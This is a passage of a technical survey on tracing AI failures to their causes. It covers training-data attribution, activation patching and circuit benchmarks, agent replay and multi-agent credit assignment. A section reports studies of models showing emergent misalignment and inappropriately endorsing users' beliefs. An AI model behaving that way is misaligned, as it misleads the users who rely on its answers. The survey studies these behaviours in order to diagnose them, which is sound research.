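The best-known objection is that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Basu, Pope and Feizi, which found that the estimates can disagree with leave-one-out retraining and are sensitive to the network's depth, the training settings and the choice of query. A later benchmark, *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), compared nine methods from four families. None of them predicted leave-one-out results noticeably better than chance on neural networks, though all of them did on logistic regression, a simple model with a single minimum.

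Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that a low correlation is to be expected if the measured effect of removing an example and retraining is mostly noise. A method could predict the average effect very well and still fail to match any single pair of training runs. In a small experiment, they found that common methods could approximate the distribution of retrained models well. The benchmark results are consistent with this reply, because TRAK did much better than chance on the LDS for neural networks, where removing half of the data produces a larger effect. But the same pattern would appear if the scores captured the broad effects of large groups and were wrong about individual examples. Only leave-one-out tests with enough runs can distinguish between the two explanations, and these tests are practical only for small models.

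The noise also affects the scores. *f-INE* (2025) repeated training with the data in a different order and compared the examples each method selected. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected noticeably different examples between runs. Averaging over several models makes the selection more stable, but it changes the question from why this model overpays to why models trained on these tickets tend to overpay. The second question is probably the better one for deciding which tickets to keep.

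Kreer and colleagues saw a related problem in their image experiments, where the LDS varied substantially between repetitions. They suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the real effect of individual examples. Noise may be a simpler explanation. The scores of their main methods rose and fell together across repetitions, which suggests that the variation came from something the methods shared, such as the retrained models. Each repetition used only 100 retrained models, one per subset.

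#### A different question from retraining

Bae and colleagues raised a deeper objection in a 2022 paper, *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* As Hong and colleagues summarize it, the estimates people compute in practice often resemble what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes the result of adjusting the finished model to fit one example less well, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. In the refund case, this would mean taking the existing model and partly undoing what it learned from one ticket, whereas training a new model without the ticket could lead to quite different parameters.

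The scores can still be useful to an engineer who wants to edit the existing model and may care more about forgetting than about retraining. But a good match with the forgetting question cannot support a claim about what would have happened without the ticket.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the strongest theoretical argument that influence functions predict the effect of retraining. They use unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every step of training, and prove that under certain conditions the result approaches the influence function as training continues. Unlike the traditional derivation, their proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.

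The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink in a particular way and training to settle at a minimum. Developers usually stop training large language models well before that, so the theorem supports influence functions most clearly for small models trained to convergence. For a model whose training stopped early, following the training steps directly is better justified but takes more computation.

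#### Shared words

Another worry is that influence scores mostly find examples that use the same words as the output. A ticket that contains "80 euros" and "late parcel" is likely to have a gradient similar to the refund prompt's. It could outrank the tickets from which the agent learned to trust the first document, because those tickets might be about something else, such as broken lamps.

A training example that nearly copies the output may have influenced it, so word overlap is not necessarily an error. But *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that attribution should measure causal influence, not similar wording. The paper removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked training examples and retrained the model from scratch to measure how much worse it became at predicting a given text. This is the right kind of test, though it covered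 only four texts. It would also be useful to remove the same number of examples that share the most words with the text and see whether the effect is just as large.

Some evidence also suggests that the scores capture meaning. In Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between words that share a meaning but are written differently, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". However, these are selected examples, and a link between two words with the same meaning falls far short of a link between a habit and the tickets that taught it.

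Part of the problem may be how methods score long documents. They commonly use the gradient of the average loss over all tokens, so a few relevant words among hundreds of others can have little effect on the score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* changed one property of the training text at a time and found that redundant and distracting material made attribution less accurate. Scoring a document by its highest-scoring tokens improved the results.

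### From an average score to one failure

Suppose the shop's method has an LDS of 0.46 and ranks ticket 4,117 first for the 80-euro payment. The LDS is an average over queries, so the method might have a correlation of 0.9 on half of them and close to zero on the rest, and the engineer does not know which kind of query the refund prompt is.

Even a high LDS on the refund prompt itself would leave the effect of ticket 4,117 uncertain. Each prediction in the test is a sum over thousands of tickets, so a method can rank these sums correctly while making large errors on individual tickets, especially if many tickets have similar effects. The ranking also doesn't show whether removing ticket 4,117 would lower the probability of writing 80 by 30 percentage points or by a hundredth of a point.

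The LDS also compares only average behaviour over training runs, so it can miss an example that matters for rare failures. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point moved the average prediction most, while removing a different one made the predictions much more variable. For the shop, removing a ticket of the second kind might leave the average payment unchanged but cause an occasional training run to produce an agent that overpays badly.

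More direct evidence would come from removing the top-ranked tickets together, retraining several times, and comparing the result with removing the same number of random tickets. Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model they fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics examples. Removing the examples their method ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy more than removing those chosen by LoGra, a competing method. The smallest group they removed contained 500 examples, so the result is evidence about the ranking as a whole, not about the top-ranked example.

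## Changing the internal components of a model

Testing whether a component matters only requires changing it and running the finished model again, whereas testing whether a ticket in the training data mattered requires retraining the model. The result of the component test also applies to the model that overpaid, rather than to the models that training on the same tickets would tend to produce.

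### Swapping one activation

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one detail. In the refund case, the first could be the agent's real input, with a policy that allows 80 euros, and the second the same text with 60 euros. The researcher also needs a measure of the behaviour, m. The usual choice is a difference between two logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Here m would be the logit of "80" minus the logit of "60". The experiment takes three runs:

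1. Run the model on the 80-euro prompt and record m.
2. Run it on the 60-euro prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the 80-euro prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.

Suppose m is 3 in the first run and −2 in the second. If replacing one attention head's output in the first run with its output from the second lowers m from 3 to 0, that head accounts for 3 of the 5 points between the prompts. This is the but-for test with a substitute that the component really produces on another input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, notes that several researchers prefer such substitutes to noise or constants because the component really produces them.

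The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. If it changed the policy's date instead of the amount, patching would test which components react to the date. But a model that ignores the date would give almost the same m on both prompts, leaving no difference to trace, even though ignoring the date was the mistake.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the 60-euro prompt and restoring one activation from the 80-euro run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes overwriting an activation as a test of whether a component is necessary, and restoring one as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry the amount and either is enough, overwriting one may change little, while restoring one may bring back much of the preference for 80.

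### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching can also target a connection, or edge, between two components. This changes what the later component receives from the earlier one, but not what other components receive from it. Patching edges gives more detail than patching whole components, but each edge needs its own run, and a large model can have billions of edges.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of an edge from component u to component v as

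score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂m/∂x_v

Here x_u is u's output on the original prompt, x′_u is its output on the second prompt, and the gradient measures how m responds to small changes in v's input. The score estimates how far patching the edge would lower m. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The version for edges is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

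Like an influence function, the estimate follows a straight line, and it can miss a large effect if the true relation is curved. Suppose that

m = 2a − a²

and that the activation a is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. The slope is 2 − 2a, which is 0 at a = 1, so attribution patching gives a score of 0.

EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points on the way from the second prompt to the original. With five points, at a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their average, 0.8, is much closer to the true effect. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the numerical representations of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations in each layer instead, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

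### From scores to a circuit

To learn how a model handles refund amounts in general, a researcher would score the edges on many pairs of prompts and average each edge's scores. The simplest way to get a circuit is then to keep the edges with the highest averages. ACDC instead tries removing edges one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Mask-based methods train a switch for each edge to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible.

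To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace everything outside the circuit, usually with values from the second prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. In the refund example, m(N) is 3 and m(∅) is −2. A circuit with m(C) = 2 has a faithfulness of 4/5, or 0.8. A circuit with m(C) = 4 has a faithfulness of 1.2, because it favors 80 more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the circuit leaves out components that make the full model favor 80 less.

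Faithfulness depends on the circuit's size, so MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarizes the results in two ways. With k as the share of edges in the circuit,

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds components that help the model give the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower when the circuits behave like the model, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2. If the faithfulness were 0.8 instead, the CPR would be 0.8 and the CMD would still be 0.2.

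CMD is the more relevant measure for tracing a failure, because a circuit that does better than the model leaves out something that made the model do worse, which may be the cause of the failure. Even CMD is not very informative about circuits small enough for a person to study, since circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for nine tenths of the area under the curve.

### Results on the benchmark

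MIB uses four tasks and four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. In the name task, usually called indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The other tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, which are split into an easy set and a hard set. The table shows some of the CMD scores, where lower is better.

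| Task and model | Random edges | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
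| Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both measures, though plain EAP matched or beat it in most of these rows. All three methods did far better than random edges, but they did worse on the science questions than on names or arithmetic, at least in Llama.

Patching every edge exactly, where that was feasible, did not always give the best results. It had the best CMD for names in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the result. They also point out that even an exact measurement of each edge alone may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

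Later entries improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another dropped edges whose scores changed sign when the team resampled the data. Its method matched or slightly beat EAP-IG-inputs on CMD for most tasks, but did much worse on colours in Llama, at 0.45 compared with 0.14.

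### Components that take over

Single edges can mislead partly because a model may compensate for a change. In the name task, some attention heads copy the right name to the output. If a researcher disables them, backup heads that had contributed little start copying the name instead. A test that disables only the main heads would therefore underestimate their role, just as the but-for test fails when either the lightning or the match would have started the fire.

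Compensation can also happen within a single head. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose the policy states the 80 euros twice, and the head gives each mention a weight of 0.5 and a third, irrelevant position a weight of 0. If the value it reads is 1 at each mention and 0 at the third position, its output is

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

If a researcher suppresses the first mention, its weight moves to the second, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only when the researcher suppresses both mentions, which moves the weight to the irrelevant position. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases the gradient for each mention nearly vanishes, so attribution patching makes the same mistake. Edin and colleagues found between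 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

GIM changes how gradients pass backward through the model. Among other corrections, it flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which approximates the effect of suppressing several positions together. On MIB, it reached an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, it did about as well as EAP-IG, so it is better at finding components that help the model but has no clear advantage in reproducing the model's behavior.

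Edin and colleagues add that the joint effect is not always the right one to estimate. An engineer who corrects only one of the two mentions needs to know that the correction will have no effect. If the shop replaces the whole document, both mentions change, so the joint effect is the relevant one.

### A circuit in unfamiliar surroundings

Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. In a circuit with 1% of the edges, most of what these components read from the residual stream comes from the second prompt. The head that carries the refund amount might then receive a mixture that no real prompt would produce, and behave in a way it never does in the intact model. A low score could mean either that the circuit lacks an important part or that its parts work badly with these replacements.

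Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and tested whether it makes researchers choose the wrong circuit. They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the model's. They measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the model, right or wrong.

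When the replacements came from other prompts, the circuit with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, with the highest rate for EAP-IG. The average loss in these cases was only about one or two prompts in a hundred, and when two circuits are that close, chance alone will often reverse their order. The behaviour test also replaced everything outside the circuit, so it had the same kind of distortion as the score it was meant to check.

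The results with zeros are harder to dismiss. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly altered published circuits without changing their size. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, ranking circuits by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when the replacement values came from other prompts, but 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit ranked higher did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

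To test the explanation, they took 100 misrankings that also held on new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the original model's signals on some connections outside them. They tried up to 50 random selections of these connections per case, and in 96 cases at least one selection ranked the better circuit higher on faithfulness for both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

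This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, since the circuits never changed. It is weaker evidence that distortion is the main cause of misranking, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close comparison. A useful control would count how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

### Whether another sample gives the same circuit

If the shop's engineers drew a different sample of refund prompts, they might find a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation by drawing 100 new datasets from each original one, with some examples repeated and others left out, and running EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index across three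 language models and three tasks was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

Circuits were more stable when tested with reworded prompts or newly generated examples, with an index of about 0.8. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

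The settings mattered even more in some cases. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, changing how EAP-IG averaged the scores and replaced activations reduced the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086. But the circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 33 edges, so a few differences lowered the overlap sharply. Many were also poor explanations of the model. On the name task, they gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

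Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for copying a token from earlier in the text, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but they worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

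The paper again attributes this to redundancy. If a model can send the same information along several routes, a method that removes edges one by one will keep one route and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. As a check, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect the difference. Because of redundancy, an edge missing from the circuit may still be able to produce the failure being traced.

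The paper also found that a common scoring shortcut hides such differences. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains any of them, so they score a much larger circuit than the one the method found. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to the instability by keeping only edges that survive changes to the data. They delete examples at random, run the discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge stays if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If each example has a probability p of deletion, they prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions do not change under up to

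r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, their usual setting for image models, r is 1. On larger datasets they could delete more examples and guarantee stability for up to 59 changes.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on new prompts of the same kind. They used 58% fewer edges on the name task, 38% fewer on a harder version of it and 75% fewer on the year task. Stability therefore did not reduce accuracy on these simple tasks. The guarantee covers only changes in the data, so a different discovery method or type of replacement could still give a different circuit. Anani and colleagues also warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour. For example, if two edges are interchangeable and each appears in half of the runs, the procedure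 drops both.

### Circuits for tasks that the model gets right

Most of this research studies successful behaviour. Arad and colleagues restricted their competition to model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, as MIB had done. This makes sense because a model that mostly guesses may have no consistent mechanism to find. But the shop wants to know why its agent went wrong, and a circuit for correct refunds may leave out the components that caused the overpayment.

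In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this by checking whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. In the name task, GPT-2 small had to choose between the two names in the sentence. With averages as replacements, four circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The best-known circuit, which researchers had built by hand, had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Failing to reproduce errors barely lowers the ordinary score because errors are rare. In one test set, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it more than 99% of the time.

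The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. Gemma-2 2B answered 38% of the hard science questions in the training data incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Some of this gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, so a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers where the scores were equally close, the gap disappeared in some of the science tests but remained for every circuit in the name task.

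One of the exceptions was an EAP-IG circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, which reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. It therefore had no bias towards success, though it missed about a third of each.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-built circuit lacked. They added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the text, chosen because they helped reproduce errors. On new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

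Because there are only two possible answers, just making the wrong name more likely would also reproduce some errors. The larger circuit did better than a version with that bias and better than circuits with the same number of random additions, so the added heads probably contribute to particular mistakes. In one example, restoring them changed which name the copying heads selected, so the circuit wrote "Courtney", as the model had, instead of the correct "Sara".

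### Starting from the misbehaviour

*RESCUE* (2026), which traces language model errors to sparse circuits, similarly criticises the faster discovery methods for aiming to preserve a behaviour rather than explain errors. An alternative is to collect examples of the misbehaviour and look for what distinguishes them from acceptable answers.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this for a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also begun to behave badly on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers sampled answers repeatedly and collected 35 pairs, each containing one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

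They looked for causes among the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large collection, here typically about 2 million. Many directions, also called latents, correspond to a recognizable theme. For direction d and token t in the prompt, the attribution score is

δ = −(g_t · d) · ((a_t − ā) · d)

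where a_t is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g_t is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation along d returned to its average. This is attribution patching with an average as the substitute, applied to a whole answer instead of a single token. It therefore suits failures that spread over a passage. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from that for the misaligned one, and kept the 100 directions with the largest average difference.

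To check the result, they steered models with each direction by changing the activations while the model wrote. They subtracted the direction from the misaligned model's activations to see whether its behaviour improved, and added it to those of a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the 100 directions had the expected effects. For comparison, they tested 100 directions chosen because their activation differed most between the two models. Fewer of these had the expected effects, and their average effect was smaller.

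Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the study with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same direction, which they call the "provocative" feature, ranked first in both studies. Texts that activated it strongly were often heated political arguments. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second.

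Steering is a real experiment, and comparing two ways of choosing directions is a useful control. But adding a direction to a well-behaved model shows only that the direction can produce the behaviour. Steering strongly towards provocative language might make many models misbehave, whatever had gone wrong in this one. Subtracting directions from the misaligned model comes closer to the but-for test. However, the subtraction experiment used newly sampled answers, so it supports a claim about the model's tendency to misbehave rather than about the cause of any one of the 35 bad answers.

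Misbehaviour can also come from something in the model that has become weaker. A related OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked for directions whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several were related to being a helpful assistant, and experiments linked them causally to good behaviour. The missing date check in the refund run might be a failure of this kind. A search limited to components that were active when the agent wrote "80" could find the head that copied the amount but miss why nothing stopped it.

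## Rerunning agents and dividing credit among their components

An engineer who cannot see inside the model can still test whether a date check would have prevented the overpayment. She can return the refund run to the moment before step 5, make the agent check the date, and let it continue from there. This kind of experiment, known as replay, resembles activation patching, but it changes a step of the run instead of an activation. It has five stages:

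1. Restore the run to its state before the chosen step, including the agent's messages and the shop's database.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action or a tool's result.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, several times, because its choices are partly random.
4. Restore the run again and continue it just as often without the change.
5. Compare the two success rates.

Without the fourth stage, the result can be misleading. Suppose the agent pays the correct 60 euros in 16 of 20 continuations with the date check and in 8 of 20 without it. The check then raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, not 80.

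### Finding the step by drawing it again

*Causal Agent Replay* offers five ways to change a recorded run: resampling the agent's action, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to another model from a given step on. It uses resampling to identify the responsible step. It keeps the recorded actions before step k, lets the agent choose again at step k, runs the agent to the end many times, and measures how often the failure disappears. Each result has a confidence interval, which can be wide. If 8 of 20 continuations succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 22% to 61%.

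Choosing the step with the largest effect does not reliably identify the step responsible, because redrawing a step also reruns everything after it. Suppose the refund agent checks the date at step 5 in 40% of attempts and always pays the right amount when it does. In the failed run, it skipped the check. Redrawing step 5 corrects the payment in 40% of reruns. Redrawing step 2, where the agent only writes an internal note, also corrects it in 40%, because the agent gets another chance to check the date at step 5. Redrawing step 6 never corrects it.

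The method therefore selects step 5, the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, as the "point of commitment". Like the definition in TraceElephant, this rule identifies the last chance to save the run, not the earliest step whose correction would have helped.

The answer can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of noticing the wrong amount at step 8. With 20 reruns, the engineer would probably see no rescues there, and the method would select step 5. With 1,000 reruns, she would see about 20 rescues, and the method would select step 8. More data can therefore move the blame from a step where recovery was fairly likely to one where it was very unlikely. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

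*Causal Agent Replay* validated its estimates only on synthetic models, which are small artificial systems with known causes and no language model. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step. This shows the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but we don't know how often the method finds the right step in a real agent run. The demonstrations used simulated tools because the method does not handle real side effects. *DoVer* and *ReplayRCA* also rerun agents from an intermediate step, but they test particular repairs.

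### What has to be restored

Replay depends on the restored run matching the original up to the chosen step. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether this holds and found that a snapshot can look perfect but be incomplete.

The missing part was the position in a stream of random numbers. A program usually takes its random numbers from a long, fixed sequence selected by a number called the seed. Each draw moves the program one place along the sequence. If a snapshot contains the database and the messages but not this position, the restored program draws different numbers than the original did.

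Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random. A fixed script, rather than a language model, continued each run, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each snapshot five times, and the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. Yet the copies differed from the continuation of the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. All five copies had started from the same wrong position in the random stream. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run.

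Comparing copies with one another therefore cannot show that they match the original. It is better to compare a restored copy with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the start by repeating the recorded actions with the same seed. In this experiment, the rebuilt runs matched in all 24 states.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The final grade never changed in these comparisons, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might react to a failed call by trying something else, but the experiment did not include one. An engineer who compares success rates also doesn't need the same tool failures to occur again, as long as they occur equally often. However, if all 20 of her reruns start from the same place in the stream, they may all have the same tool failures, which would give her much less evidence than 20 independent reruns.

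The model can be another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original, whereas all 34 replies matched on a system they controlled. A team that uses a model hosted by another company may therefore be unable to replay a run exactly, and would have to rely on repeated runs and a control without the change.

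#### When a replay counts as faithful

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the agent's recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an older collection from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, without using a model to generate new actions. A replay passed if two separate attempts both printed the same text, made the same database changes, and received the same verdict and test counts from the benchmark's grader as the original run.

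With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. The difference came largely from login tokens, which are temporary passwords that contain an expiry time. Of the 30 runs with at least two login requests, the resets raised the number that passed from 1 to 27. The other 41 runs passed either way.

Much of this difference was harmless, at least for the recorded code. The table shows how the number of accepted replays depends on what has to match. One run did not finish within the time limit, so at most 70 replays could be confirmed in each of the last two rows.

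| What has to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The strictest test gives a gap of 26 runs, which shrinks to 4 without the printed text. In those four runs, the final database rows differed. The middle test leaves out the printed text, even though a language model reads that text and could respond differently to it. A debugging study that kept only the 42 runs that passed the strictest test would lose nearly all the runs with repeated logins, and those runs were often long. Liu and Lu did not measure whether excluding them would change the ranking of debugging methods.

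Even a replay that passes every check can behave differently once someone changes the next action. In one run with 20 logins, both reconstructions passed, but the generator had produced 20 different tokens in one and the same token every time in the other. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out and tried to use the first token again. This worked in the reconstruction with different tokens and created a playlist, but the app refused in the other because logging out had cancelled the shared token. None of the original checks could detect this difference, because the program had printed only its first token and the database did not record which tokens were cancelled. Liu and Lu chose this single case to show the mechanism, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

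A faithful replay of the refund agent would need the document store as it was that day, the login state, the random stream and a simulated bank. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that the text history cannot restore hidden state, irreversible actions or external services that have changed. If the shop has since deleted the old policy, the replay may succeed for a reason unrelated to the date check.

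### Credit over many runs

Replay can explain one failed run, but someone who trains a team of agents needs to know how much each agent usually contributes, so that training can reinforce useful behaviour. This problem, known as credit assignment, is difficult because the team often receives only one reward at the end. If every agent gets the team's reward, an agent that did nothing useful gets as much as the one that solved the task.

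The difference reward compares the team's result with what the result would have been without one agent's contribution. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give it as

D_a = r(s, u) − r(s, (u without a's action, c_a))

Here s is the situation, u is the list of all the agents' actions, r is the team's reward, and c_a is a default action that replaces agent a's real one. Suppose one agent at the shop finds the policy and another makes the payment. The finder's difference reward is 1 if the refund is correct with the finder's message (reward 1) but wrong with an empty message (reward 0), and it is 0 if the refund is correct either way.

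Foerster and colleagues saw two drawbacks. Someone has to choose the default action, and every agent needs its own additional simulation. Their method, COMA, replaces the default with an average over the actions the agent could have taken, and replaces the simulation with a critic, a network that learns to predict the team's future reward. The credit for agent a is

A_a = Q(s, u) − Σ π_a(u′) · Q(s, (u without a's action, u′))

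Q is the critic's prediction, and π_a(u′) is the probability that agent a would choose action u′ given what it has observed. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. Suppose the finder can return the current policy, the old policy or nothing:

| Finder's action | Probability | Predicted reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.34 |
| Old policy | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.46 |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.16 |

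The baseline is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.56, and each credit is the predicted reward minus 0.56. Returning the old policy therefore gets negative credit even in a run where the payment agent happened to catch the mistake.

Foerster and colleagues developed COMA for battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit chooses from a short list of actions and all units act at the same time. Language-model agents fit this setting poorly because their actions are whole messages, with too many alternatives to list, and later agents read and respond to those messages. Keeping the payment agent's action fixed while changing the policy it received would hide how the policy affects that action.

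#### Running the alternatives

A team that communicates through text makes a more direct test possible. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, introduced C3, which returns a run to the moment before one message, asks the same agent for several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times with each. The credit for a message is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. If three versions of the finder's message lead to correct refunds in 3, 2 and 1 of 4 continuations, the credit for the first is

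0.75 − (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

The method is a form of replay, so it also has to restore the original conditions faithfully. Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish recorded information, which the system can restore, from random events, which it can redraw with the right probabilities. If the outcome also depends on something the system neither restores nor redraws, the credit may be wrong. Their experiments avoided this difficulty because the agents solved mathematics problems and read only recorded text.

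In a team of two, one agent wrote a plan and the other solved the problem. The researchers ran each alternative plan 16 times to get a reference ranking. C3, using only 4 separate continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference. That is close to the practical ceiling, since two references of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on C3's data to predict credit without running the alternatives reached only 0.29, and up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

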